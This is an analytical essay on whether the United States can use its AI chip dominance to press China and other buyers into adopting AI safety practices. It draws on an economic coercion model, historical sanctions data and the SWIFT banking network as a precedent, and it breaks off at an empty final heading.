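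*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States leads China by only a few months in AI research but has about nine times as much computing power. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which Parrack thinks could make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then move some of its computing power to safety work and still keep up. This supports Amodei's view that the chip advantage gives American developers room to be cautious. But the advantage might also be large enough for the United States to trade some of it away. If the United States sold China a ninth of its own computing power, China's would double and the ratio would still be 4 to 1. That would be a large concession, but the United States would keep its lead, at least by this crude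 measure.

Amodei's policy towards other countries looks a good deal like conditional access. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chipmaking tools freely while denying them to adversaries. The coalition would coordinate rules on AI risks, including the outside testing of powerful models that Amodei wants in American law. Less democratic countries could join later if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would. O'Keefe's Chips for Peace is similar, but differs in practice over how to treat China now.

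Anthropic says a large lead would itself give the United States "significant leverage" to make Beijing cooperate on AI governance, but does not explain what Washington would offer. It would apparently not offer chips, since in November 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again called for safety coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee, a China analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to chips. China might still cooperate because it fears its own models.

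A big American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard warns that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan if they thought the lead would soon become permanent. The Cairo Review essay raises the same fear.

It is hard to establish whether denial has worked so far. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China by raising costs, despite poor enforcement. It argues that China still has competitive models because controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House official, says critics should ask where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls.

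Anthropic would benefit commercially from the policy it recommends. Its closed models compete with Chinese models that are often cheaper and that anyone can download. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes this point in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), though Chinese state media have their own reasons to publish it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it, and was preparing to go public while advertising a possible $30 trillion market. Anthropic also needs many chips, and may find them easier to buy if fewer go to China. However, some of its proposals would cost it money, such as requiring outside testing and letting the government block a model's release.

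### Open sales: buyers depend only on what they can buy

Supporters of open sales agree with the leverage camp that foreign dependence on American technology is valuable, but they think the way to preserve it is to keep selling. A company that has trained its programmers on CUDA, moved its data to an American cloud and built its products around an American model would find it expensive to switch. The first seller to reach a new market therefore has a large advantage. Industry sources cited in Winter-Levy gave this as one reason for Microsoft's partnership with G42.

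The opportunity may be brief because China could soon offer foreign governments decent local data centres. Running a model can take less advanced chips than training one, so China could do this even if its best chips remain far behind. Some supporters also expect the technology to spread the values of the country that makes it. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump chose for the State Department's top economic post, contrasted American AI built around privacy and free speech with Chinese AI built for surveillance and censorship.

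Many in this camp expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. If they are right, using AI widely matters more than inventing it first, and a two-year lead in frontier models is not worth losing many customers. Someone who expects AI to surpass the best human experts in two years will give up those customers to keep the lead. Much of the disagreement between supporters of diffusion and supporters of control comes from these different timelines, which evidence about the chip trade cannot settle.

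The Trump administration has adopted parts of the argument. In July 2025, when it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Huang likewise wants the world's developers, including Chinese ones, to build on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that former officials from Trump's first term and other security experts wrote to Lutnick calling the decision "a strategic misstep".

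An executive order that same month created the American AI Exports Program for other countries. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The government can support the chosen groups with loans and guarantees. The packages must comply with export controls and include measures to secure the AI systems. These are at most security conditions, because the order does not require buyers to test their own models for dangerous abilities.

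Anthropic has moved part of the way towards this position. Its *Securing America's Compute Advantage* backed the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on computing power abroad, partly to keep the largest data centres in the United States. By May 2026 the company was urging the government to promote American AI exports to countries other than China. But Amodei still rejects treating AI as an instrument of trade policy, and compares it to nuclear weapons.

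Selling to China may also weaken the case for selling everywhere else. In the more pessimistic of its two scenarios, Anthropic imagines China meeting its own needs partly with American chips and exporting the older chips it makes itself. Huawei would then compete with American suppliers in poorer countries because Nvidia had supplied Huawei's customers in China. This is only a scenario, but Lutnick's argument doesn't obviously account for it.

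A more basic problem with open sales is that the supplier cannot make much use of buyers' dependence to promote safety if they stay only because nobody threatens them. Supporters could reply that some safety comes with the product. A Nigerian bank that rents an American model, for example, gets the developer's built-in safeguards without anyone negotiating for them. This works for companies that use hosted models, but a developer that buys chips to train its own model gets no safeguards with them.

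Nvidia has a clear financial interest in selling to China. China, including Hong Kong, brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and when the US government stopped H20 sales that spring, the company wrote off $4.5 billion. Any safety or security condition on a sale could lose Nvidia a customer. Nvidia would therefore have reason to make the captive-market argument whether or not it is right.

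### What the dispute turns on

The positions differ on how much a supplier can demand. If AI will decide military power, China should be willing to give a great deal for chips but very unwilling to accept limits on what it does with them. The importance of AI therefore does not by itself show that leverage over China is strong. Winter-Levy warns that a government could underrate its chips and sell them for minor concessions, or overrate them and lose the deal and perhaps the customer.

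Another disagreement is over how fast substitutes will arrive and, separately, whether US pressure speeds their arrival. If Chinese chips will become competitive in ten years regardless of US policy, the United States should bargain now, while it still has leverage. If each threat brings that date closer, it should save its threats for something important. Substitutes may also arrive sooner for some uses than for others, since a chip that cannot train a frontier model may be good enough to run a small one.

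Advocates of conditional access also need a precedent in which a buyer adopted safer practices in exchange for a technology, and the nuclear deals mostly secured promises not to divert material. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and accepted security protocols, but those concessions concern whom it works with and how it guards its technology. Advocates of denial or open sales don't need such a precedent, because neither policy requires the buyer to change how it builds AI.

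They are also easier to verify, since locating chips is simpler than learning how a developer tested its model. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, would make companies verify where their chips are. Amodei's outside evaluators might be able to learn how an American company tested its model, but getting them into a Chinese company would be difficult. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

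Finally, a buyer has to believe both the supplier's threat to stop selling if the buyer refuses and its promise to keep selling if the buyer complies. American policy has made the threat fairly believable. The promise is less believable, particularly to China, because Amodei proposed safety cooperation in the same essay as measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Singer nevertheless thinks Beijing may change its mind about slowing down as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China would then have a reason to adopt safety practices even if it didn't trust the United States or buy anything from it.

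## How much a dominant supplier can demand

Even a buyer that believes both the threat and the promise has to decide whether the chips are worth what the supplier demands. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, March 2026) formally models this decision. The paper calls the dominant supplier country a hegemon. Its main example is financial services, and its estimates cover finance and trade in general, so applying it to AI chips takes some guesswork. But it shows how quickly leverage can shrink once buyers have a partial substitute, and why a supplier may gain more by promising to limit its demands.

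### The buyer's choice

The model has three stages. Governments first set taxes, subsidies and restrictions on their own companies, such as a subsidy for a domestic alternative. The hegemon then makes each foreign company a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may require the company to pay money or change what it buys. Finally, companies accept or refuse, and production takes place. A company that refuses loses access to everything the hegemon controls.

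The company accepts if

V − T ≥ V°

where V is its profit with the hegemon's input, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V° is its profit without the input, after it has found the best alternative. The gap between V and V° is the hegemon's power. Suppose a data-centre company would earn $100 million a year with American chips and $70 million with Chinese ones. The United States could then impose conditions that cost the company up to $30 million, but at $31 million the company would do better to refuse.

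Smuggling and other leaks reduce this power, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) explain in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*. If a cut-off has only a 50% chance of working, the company's expected loss from refusing is half of the $30 million, so it will accept conditions costing up to $15 million.

The model leaves out retaliation by buyers and the supplier's own losses, both of which matter a great deal with China. Only the hegemon can make threats in the model, whereas China could respond by withholding rare earths. The model's hegemon also loses nothing by punishing a company, because each company is tiny compared with the market, but Nvidia would lose significant revenue if it lost China as a market.

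### A worked example

Suppose an input makes up a share *b* of a buyer's costs, and one supplier, or a group acting together, provides a share *s* of that input. The elasticity of substitution, *e*, measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's version with another's. It has to be above 1 here, and a higher number means closer substitutes. If the buyer loses the supplier and rearranges its purchases as well as it can, its output is multiplied by

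(1 − s)^(b/(e − 1))

Clayton and colleagues give this formula for losing foreign capital or technology, but theirs has a separate factor for diminishing returns to scale, which the example folds into *b*. The March 2026 paper measures lost profits instead of lost output, which makes the percentages several times larger. It also treats domestic alternatives separately from foreign ones.

The table shows the loss of output for three values of *b*, with *e* set at 3. All these parameters are invented.

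| Supplier's share of the input | Input is 1% of costs | Input is 10% of costs | Input is 50% of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 21% | 68% |
| 90% | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 3% | 16% |

When an input makes up 10% of a buyer's costs, losing the dominant supplier reduces the buyer's output by 21% if a rival has 1% of the market, but by only 11% if the rival has 10%. The rival's growth from 10% to 50% of the market would reduce the loss by less than its growth from 1% to 10%. Clayton and colleagues also compare controlling 95% of an input with controlling 85%, and argue that an alternative with a 10% share lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. The rival gains little power of its own, since a buyer that lost the 10% supplier would lose only about 0.5% of its output. A Gulf state that bought a tenth of its chips from Huawei might therefore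 weaken American threats considerably without becoming dependent on China.

A mediocre substitute can be enough for a buyer to refuse an ambitious safety demand, but refusing a modest one takes a much stronger substitute. Suppose that testing models for dangerous abilities would reduce the buyer's output by 2%, and a long pause in development would reduce it by 15%. A supplier with 99% of the market could obtain either. Once a rival had 10%, the dominant supplier could no longer obtain the pause, but it could still obtain the tests even if its own share fell to half.

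For chips, the right value of *b* depends on the target. A developer might spend half its budget on computing, but AI chips are a small share of a whole economy's costs. The same threat could therefore cripple the developer but barely affect national output. A government may still care a great deal about the developer because it expects AI to bring military power or future growth, neither of which is counted in today's output.

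The right value of *e* is probably higher for chips that run small models than for chips that train frontier models, because that training requires thousands of chips to work well together. If *e* were 1.5 instead of 3, losing a supplier with a 90% share would reduce output in the middle column by 37% instead of 11%. If *e* were 6, the loss would be less than 5%.

The share *s* should include every supplier that would join the cut-off. In high-bandwidth memory, for example, if the American and Korean suppliers together held 99% of the market, a joint cut-off would reduce the buyer's output by 21% under the middle column's assumptions. A cut-off by Micron alone, with its 18% share, would reduce it by only about 1%. The last ally to join adds the most power, which presumably puts it in a strong position to ask for something in return.

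If Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from nearly 95% to about 50%, as Jensen Huang has said, the loss in the middle column would fall from 14% to 3%. This calculation probably exaggerates how much leverage the United States has lost. The formula assumes that buyers can get as much as they want from the remaining suppliers at the same price. That is reasonable for a small country but much less so for China, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's if every Chinese developer needs them at once.

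The formula also fails when a supplier controls 100% of an input. It then predicts that losing the supplier would cut the buyer's output to zero, even if the input is only 1% of the buyer's costs. Clayton and colleagues exclude this case. ASML's monopoly on EUV machines is a strong chokepoint, but no country would stop producing everything for lack of them.

The paper's estimates, based on 2019 data, suggest that China would be hard to pressure. Singapore and Mexico are among the countries most exposed to a US-led coalition in these estimates, and China is the least exposed of the countries charted. Large countries produce most of what they use, which limits what any foreign supplier can take away. However, the estimates combine all goods and services, so leverage from chips alone could be stronger or weaker.

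### Why buyers prepare and suppliers might hold back

In the model, the hegemon takes the whole gap between V and V°, so the data-centre company ends up with $70 million whether it accepts or refuses. Its government can help it only by raising that figure, and the obvious way to do so is to subsidise a domestic alternative before the hegemon makes any threat.

In the simplest version of the model, each government goes further and bans the hegemon's product, because both that product and the home alternative become more useful as more companies use them. Any purchase from the hegemon takes a user away from the home alternative, and the hegemon keeps the benefit. But once every government has banned the product, the hegemon has no power left, and each of the other countries is worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

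A complete ban is an extreme result, and the more general version of the model predicts only a shift away from the hegemon. Governments would do best not to intervene if each company's purchases affected neither prices nor other companies' productivity. AI chips seem closer to the case in which governments should intervene, because CUDA and Huawei's software both become more useful as more people use them. The captive-market argument against export bans can therefore also apply to conditional sales, if buyers expect the conditions to take away most of what they gain from buying.

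Some evidence suggests that companies react like this. Clayton and colleagues used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for responses to economic pressure, and found that Chinese companies responded to the US chip controls by increasing research and development at home. Because the controls were a ban, this does not show how the companies would have responded to a milder demand.

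The hegemon can do better by limiting what it takes. If the United States could bind itself never to impose conditions costing the data-centre company more than $10 million, the company would keep $90 million, and its government would have much less reason to push it towards Chinese chips. The United States would get $10 million worth of concessions instead of none. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a hegemon and its buyers are both better off if the hegemon commits to taking a small enough fraction of the buyers' profits than if it sets no limit. They suggest that institutions such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization have partly served this purpose for the United States.

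This gives Chips for Peace and similar schemes an advantage that they do not stress. A treaty with a short, fixed list of safety conditions would reassure buyers that next year's licence will not also require a vote at the United Nations or a break with Huawei. Safety tests may suit such a commitment well, because they probably cost far less than the chips are worth. A large slowdown would be harder to include if the treaty set a low limit on what the supplier could demand.

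The model leaves out how a government makes its commitment believable, and buyers who have watched recent changes in US chip policy might want more than a presidential statement. Self-restraint also makes sense only for a supplier that wants to keep its customers. If Washington wants to deny China American chips, it has no reason to make China comfortable buying them.

Offers may give buyers less reason to seek other suppliers than threats do. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* distinguishes between promising a buyer something extra and threatening to take away what it has. A buyer that refuses an offer keeps what it already had, so offers give companies less reason to rearrange their supply chains in advance. By this reasoning, offering a large new shipment of chips to a country that has few should encourage less substitution than threatening to cut off a country that already relies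 on them. But the difference may not last, because once the country has built its data centres around the chips, it has to worry about whether the next shipment will come.

### Pressing companies or governments

A supplier country can also choose whether to press a foreign company or that company's government. To keep ASML's machines out of China, for example, the United States could threaten either ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares the two approaches in a model of a small country with two industries. One industry can work only with the supplier country's input. The other can also use a rival's product, such as Huawei equipment, and the supplier country wants it to stop using that product.

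If the hegemon presses companies one by one, each company considers only its own costs. Every company that drops Huawei makes its equipment less useful to the others, so the next one has less reason to resist. A government would take this effect into account, because it knows that the equipment would remain useful if the whole country refused. But the hegemon can also threaten a government with damage to the first industry to change what the second buys. It can't do this with individual companies, since a firm in the first industry doesn't control what firms in the second buy.

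The hegemon therefore does better to press companies when the ones it wants to change depend heavily on its input, or when the rival's product needs many users to work well. It does better to press governments when its power lies mostly over other industries, or when it cares enough about stopping the behaviour to give up payments from one industry to change another.

AI laboratories seem like good targets for direct pressure because there are few of them and they spend heavily on computing. The United States could require American cloud companies to rent large clusters only to laboratories that test their models. A laboratory without another source of chips would probably agree.

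But pressing laboratories one at a time may work less well for safety tests than it does for Huawei equipment. As more laboratories carry out the tests, their rivals gain more by skipping them, so refusing becomes more attractive, at least for laboratories that can get chips elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues briefly consider an activity that becomes more profitable as fewer companies do it, and conclude that the hegemon would lose power by pressing companies separately. A government could avoid this problem by imposing the tests on all its laboratories at once. The effect might also reverse if customers came to expect tested models and avoided the others.

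A government is also the more useful target when the supplier has little power over the laboratory but a lot over the rest of the economy. For example, a country's best laboratory might train on Huawei chips while its banks and carmakers run on American cloud services. The United States could do little to the laboratory directly, but it could threaten to cut off the country's cloud access unless the government regulated the laboratory. This would be a drastic way to obtain a safety test, and the government might well respond by looking for another cloud provider.

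The company-by-company approach does not fit China well. The model assumes that the target country's government stays passive while the hegemon pressures that country's companies, an assumption the paper calls "not innocuous". Beijing could forbid Chinese labs to accept American conditions, or compensate those that lost chips by refusing. In practice, the United States would be bargaining with the Chinese government even if it made its offer to a company.

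A hegemon might prefer to deal with European governments separately, because each would ignore how its concession affects its neighbours. Smaller countries that buy AI chips might therefore get milder conditions by negotiating together, so they have reason to be wary of the separate deals that American supporters of leverage prefer.

### What economic sanctions have achieved

The formal model can show what would make a threat strong, but not how often governments give in. The best-known evidence on that comes from a collection of sanctions cases that the economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues began in the early 1980s. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) found that sanctions succeeded in about a third of cases and that success depended heavily on the goal. Hufbauer's later update, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, covers 224 episodes between 1914 and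 2014. The table adds together the update's figures for its two periods.

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change in policy | 23 | 46 | 50% |
| Regime change or democracy | 29 | 90 | 32% |
| Weakening military potential | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Other major change in policy | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 20 | 20% |

Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded half the time, while each type of larger demand succeeded in a third of cases or fewer. This fits the model's central condition that the target must lose less by complying than by refusing. For the most ambitious demands other than regime change, successful cases cost the target nearly ten times as much as failed ones. Even so, Hufbauer finds at most a weak link between economic harm and willingness to change policy.

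None of the categories corresponds to an AI safety standard. A requirement to test models before release might count as a modest change in policy. Asking China to stop developing frontier models would probably look to Beijing more like an attempt to weaken its military potential.

Hufbauer's team defines success generously. The sender need only achieve part of its goals, as long as the sanctions contributed substantially to the result. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed an earlier version of the data and accepted only about 5% of the cases as successes, largely because he thought military force had decided many of the others or the target had never made the concession. Another reanalysis, using a different statistical method, found that most of the relationships behind the team's policy advice were not statistically significant. The contrast between modest and ambitious goals is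 plausible, but the exact percentages depend a good deal on judgement.

The data could also make economic pressure look weaker than it is. A government that gives in as soon as it expects a threat may leave no public dispute for researchers to count. The collection includes some threats that worked without sanctions being imposed, such as those that ended Taiwan's pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s and reversed a coup in Paraguay in 1996, but it must miss many less public ones.

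The type of sanction seems to matter too. *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that ordinary trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change about 40% of the time. For most targeted sanctions, including those on a single sector, the figure is about 20%. Chip controls cover a single sector, though an unusually important one.

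Unilateral US sanctions have also become less successful. According to Hufbauer, 10 of 19 succeeded between 1914 and 1969, but only 11 of 54 did from 1970 to 2014. Larger coalitions do not reliably do better, because members often weaken the sanctions to reach agreement. This is a problem for chip controls, which depend on allies.

Sanctions have succeeded much more often when the two sides were on good terms before the dispute. In the 204 episodes for which Hufbauer reports this comparison, they succeeded 46% of the time when relations had been cordial, 33% when neutral and 18% when hostile. Most of the partial successes against hostile countries also involved military force or the threat of it. Democracies gave in 47% of the time, compared with 27% for autocracies.

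Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, found a similar pattern and explained it by how much future conflict each side expects. A government that expects more conflicts with the country imposing sanctions worries that a concession now will weaken it in the next one, so it resists even when resistance is expensive. An ally worries less about this and can concede on a particular issue. Yet governments are more willing to impose sanctions on adversaries than on allies. They therefore use sanctions most readily where they are likely to gain the least, which Drezner called the sanctions paradox.

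In the AI chip trade, this suggests that the United States could more easily get Japan, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates to accept safety conditions than China. Allies may be willing to adopt reasonable tests without a threat, in which case leverage over them adds little. China's agreement would matter most for a global slowdown, and its leaders would have to consider how each concession might affect the next dispute.

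## SWIFT: exclusion from bank messaging and security rules for members

Hufbauer's sanctions data cover many kinds of trade, and in most of them a buyer can find another seller. International banking is a closer comparison with AI chips because nearly every bank relies on one messaging network, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT). Governments have used that reliance to cut off banks in Iran and Russia. SWIFT has also used it to make its members improve their computer security, with far less resistance.

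### Messages, members and overseers

SWIFT carries payment messages, not money. Suppose a Brazilian importer owes dollars to a factory in Thailand. The importer's bank sends a SWIFT message to a bank in New York where it keeps an account, asking it to pay the factory's bank. The New York bank checks the message and moves the money on its own books. Without SWIFT, the Brazilian bank would still have its dollars, but it would have to send its instructions by slower or less secure means, as banks did with telex before they founded SWIFT in 1973.

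To stop the payments themselves, a government has to forbid banks from dealing with the target. The United States and the European Union have usually done this alongside a SWIFT cut-off, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing access to SWIFT messaging.

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative owned by its users. The National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024) reports that about 11,800 users in more than 200 countries sent an average of 47.6 million messages a day in 2023. The more a country's banks use the network, the more shares they hold and the more directors they can have on the board. The central banks of eleven rich countries and the European Central Bank oversee SWIFT, with Belgium's in the lead. SWIFT also lists the central banks of China and Russia as members of a wider oversight forum. The overseers have so far relied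 on persuasion. In *The 2025 financial and market infrastructures and payment services report* (2025), Vincent Versluys of the Belgian central bank describes a new Belgian law that will make some of their requirements enforceable once SWIFT is formally designated under it, a step Versluys expected in 2026.

SWIFT has to obey Belgian and EU law and has no authority to decide on sanctions itself. The EU can therefore order it directly to disconnect a bank, while the United States has to persuade the EU or put pressure on SWIFT.

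Clayton and colleagues explain that banks find SWIFT hard to leave because each bank wants to be on the network that the others already use. A new network with better software could still be useless to a bank whose partners had not joined. SWIFT (2014) reported more than 10,500 customers, and despite two rounds of exclusions since then, the number had grown to about 12,000 by 2025, according to Versluys.

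### Iran in 2012 and 2018

In 2012 the United States and the EU wanted Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme, which they suspected was meant to produce a bomb. FDD's *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours sanctions, recounts that the US Congress authorised the president to punish anyone who provided financial messaging to Iran's central bank or other listed banks. In March 2012 the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them, up to 30 banks according to a press report that FDD cites.

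On the day the cut-off was announced, Patrick Clawson, research director of The Washington Institute, predicted that it would matter at least as much as the earlier sanctions on Iranian oil (*Impact of SWIFT decision immediate, significant*, 2012).

In July 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its uranium enrichment, give up most of its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors. The EU took many Iranian banks off its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them. Iran regained access after meeting a demand, which is how leverage is supposed to work, but other factors may also have led to the deal. Iran had lost much of its oil income and the use of large foreign reserves, Iranians had elected a president in 2013 who promised to get sanctions lifted, and the United States had accepted that Iran could keep some enrichment. Nobody can say whether Iran would have made the same deal without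 the return of SWIFT access.

The second attempt went badly. In May 2018 the United States left the agreement, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. Washington demanded that Iran end enrichment, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles and withdraw its forces from Syria. European governments opposed the change, and no EU regulation required SWIFT to act. SWIFT nevertheless suspended some Iranian banks that November, calling the step "regrettable" and saying it was protecting the stability of the global financial system. American pressure probably explains more of the decision, since US sanctions on SWIFT or its directors' banks would have been very damaging.

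Iran met none of the main demands, and in 2019 it began to exceed the agreement's limits on enrichment. The 2018 demands were much larger than those of 2012, and fewer countries supported them. Iran had also just learned that compliance did not guarantee access. A government considering safety tests in return for chips would have the same worry about the next US administration.

With the suspension, the United States got a European company to cut off customers whom European governments wanted it to keep. This suggests that Washington can sometimes use a chokepoint in an allied country without that country's consent, though doing so gives the ally a reason to reduce its dependence.

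### Russia from 2022

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, some politicians called for Russia's removal from SWIFT. SWIFT replied that it was a neutral cooperative and that others wanted it to disconnect Israel. Russian banks kept their access until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The EU then ordered SWIFT to disconnect several named Russian banks in March and more in June, including Sberbank, Russia's largest. It had delayed disconnecting Sberbank, and left Gazprombank connected for longer, because European companies still had to pay for Russian energy.

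Western governments demanded that Russia stop the war and withdraw. They also wanted to make the war harder to pay for, which is closer to denial. Russia did not withdraw, and the EU had SWIFT disconnect more banks in March and July 2025.

Clayton and colleagues think the financial sanctions had a "somewhat muted effect" partly because Russia had prepared by developing its own payment system after 2014 and connecting to Chinese ones. This is a plausible interpretation, not an estimate. High energy prices in 2022, the exempted banks and growing trade with China and India also softened the sanctions' effect. Even without alternative payment systems, Russia might well have refused to comply, since attempts to stop a military adventure had the lowest success rate in Hufbauer's data.

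Neither the Iranian nor the Russian case gives much support to the idea that a cut-off alone can force a major change of policy. The institutions that lost access also could not meet the demands themselves, since an Iranian commercial bank cannot stop uranium enrichment and a Russian one cannot withdraw an army. Any concession depended on whether their governments cared enough about the banks to give way.

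### How far the substitutes have come

Russia's central bank created its System for Transfer of Financial Messages (SPFS) in response to the sanctions of 2014, years before the EU listed any Russian bank for disconnection from SWIFT. The prospect of exclusion was apparently enough to prompt work on a substitute.

SPFS has since stopped growing. The Russian news report *Число участников СПФС в I полугодии сократилось до 573 организаций* (Interfax, 2026) gives 573 participants in mid-2026, down from 584 in 2024. SPFS traffic fell 11% in 2025. Some of it may return, because the central bank says several large banks had moved their messages to the bank's payment system only temporarily.

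In June 2024 the EU banned its banks operating outside Russia from using SPFS. That November the US Treasury warned that it might treat a foreign bank's joining as a red flag and take tougher action against the bank. A dominant supplier can therefore hold back a substitute by threatening the customers who might adopt it, at least while they need the supplier more than the substitute. It is difficult to check how well the threat has worked because Russia's central bank has kept the list of participants secret since April 2022.

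Unlike SWIFT, which only carries messages, China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) also settles payments in yuan. Direct participants hold accounts in the system, and indirect participants go through them. China Daily (2026) reports that CIPS opened in October 2015 with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants, and that it handled 180.2 trillion yuan (about $26.4 trillion) in 2025. By the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The report adds that nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions use CIPS in some way.

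But CIPS still depends on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large proportion of its transactions (FXC Intelligence, 2026). Losing SWIFT would disrupt many CIPS payments, though direct participants can send messages within CIPS itself. The yuan also remains a minor currency in international payments, accounting for less than 3% of the value of payments through SWIFT in June 2026, compared with 51% for the dollar. That share excludes yuan payments that bypass SWIFT, so it understates the currency's use, but probably not by enough to close the gap.

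It is harder to say how much sanctions have contributed to the growth of CIPS. China had reason to worry after the exclusion of Iran and the calls to exclude Russia, but it also wanted foreigners to use its currency. Lu Lei, a deputy governor of its central bank, gives both financial security and the international use of the yuan as reasons for building the system. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to compare banks in countries that fear US sanctions with banks in countries that trade just as much with China but do not fear them, rather than only count participants.

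Banks outside mainland China made up 57% of indirect participants in early 2020 and 65% in early 2026. FXC Intelligence describes the rise as gradual and strongest among China's neighbours. On this rough evidence, expanding trade looks like a more likely cause than a rush to escape sanctions.

Events in early 2026 fit the sanctions explanation better. CIPS handled a record daily average of 920.5 billion yuan in March, after US attacks on Iran. Middle Eastern buyers and sellers reportedly wanted more yuan for oil deals, and Iran wanted yuan for tolls on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. An economist at Standard Chartered also credited the currency's stability and the growing number of participants. By May the average had fallen back to 674 billion yuan, only 5% more than a year earlier.

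The number of CIPS participants has also grown faster than the value of its payments. CIPS had 1,683 participants in May 2025, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2025), and about 10% more fifteen months later. The value of its payments grew by only 3% in 2025, while 经济日报 puts the growth of all cross-border payments at 6.9%. The two growth rates may not cover the same kinds of payment, but there is no sign in them that CIPS is taking over the market. Many banks may have joined in case they lose access to SWIFT or need to deal with someone who has.

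Insurance of this kind can still weaken a threat, because a substitute reduces the dominant supplier's power by more than its small market share suggests. A Russian company that trades mainly with China needs one reliable way to pay and receive yuan, which CIPS can provide without rivalling SWIFT elsewhere.

### Security rules after the Bangladesh theft

SWIFT's security rules for its members come close to the precedent that advocates of conditional access to AI chips need. In February 2016 thieves exploited poor security at Bangladesh's central bank to break into its computers, then used its SWIFT connection to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank accepted some of the orders as genuine, and the thieves got away with about $81 million. They did this without breaking into SWIFT's central network.

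SWIFT responded with the Customer Security Programme, which sets rules for the computers that its customers connect to the network. "The security of global banking can only be ensured collectively," its chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, said in an announcement carried by FF News. The 2024 version contained 25 mandatory controls and 7 advisory ones, according to *Swift Customer Security Programme v2024*, a guide by BDO, an accounting firm that assesses compliance. SWIFT revises the list every year and sometimes makes an advisory control mandatory. In the 2024 version, it made the control on outsourced critical work mandatory because more banks were using outside contractors and cloud services. SWIFT published that version in mid-2023 and gave users until the end of 2024 to confirm that they complied.

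According to SWIFT's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation*, each user files a declaration between July and December every year stating which security controls it meets, and an independent assessor has to support the declaration. A new user must file before it can connect. If an existing user files nothing, fails a mandatory control or skips the assessment, SWIFT can report that user to its financial supervisor through an application that the supervisor can check at any time.

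Users can also ask to see one another's declarations. A bank that receives payment orders from a partner wants to know whether thieves could have sent them, and it can impose extra checks on a careless partner or stop dealing with it. SWIFT said this openness was driving compliance, and FF News later quoted SWIFT's head of customer security as saying that a growing number of customers were consulting the declarations. SWIFT has an interest in saying so, but the mechanism makes sense. It lets thousands of banks enforce the rules without SWIFT having to expel anyone.

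At the end of 2023, 86% of SWIFT users had a valid security declaration and 84% reported that they met every mandatory control, according to the National Bank of Belgium. These shares had hardly changed since 2021. Users whose declarations had independent support sent 99% of SWIFT's traffic, so the remaining users must mostly be small. That is only partly reassuring, because thieves look for the weakest bank with money to steal, regardless of how many messages it sends.

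SWIFT also defines "independent" broadly. In an interview with Eurofi (2025), the SWIFT executive Marianne Demarchi said that the programme requires audits at every endpoint. A bank may use its own staff for these, provided they work in a separate department such as internal audit, and about half of the banks with an independent assessment did this in 2023. The quality of assessors varied enough that SWIFT began certifying them that year. Supervisors with access to the declarations also used them less than SWIFT's overseers had hoped.

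Fraud seems to have fallen. SWIFT told its overseers that incidents were declining and that, from the start of 2021, no customer had reported a fraudulent message being sent over the network. The Belgian central bank credits the programme. However, over the same years SWIFT also introduced tools that flag suspicious payments and stop or recall them, and criminals may have moved to easier targets. The requirement for independent assessments took effect only in mid-2021, so it cannot explain why reports of such messages stopped at the start of that year. The controls probably helped, but there is no comparable group of banks without them to show by how much.

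### Why members accepted the rules

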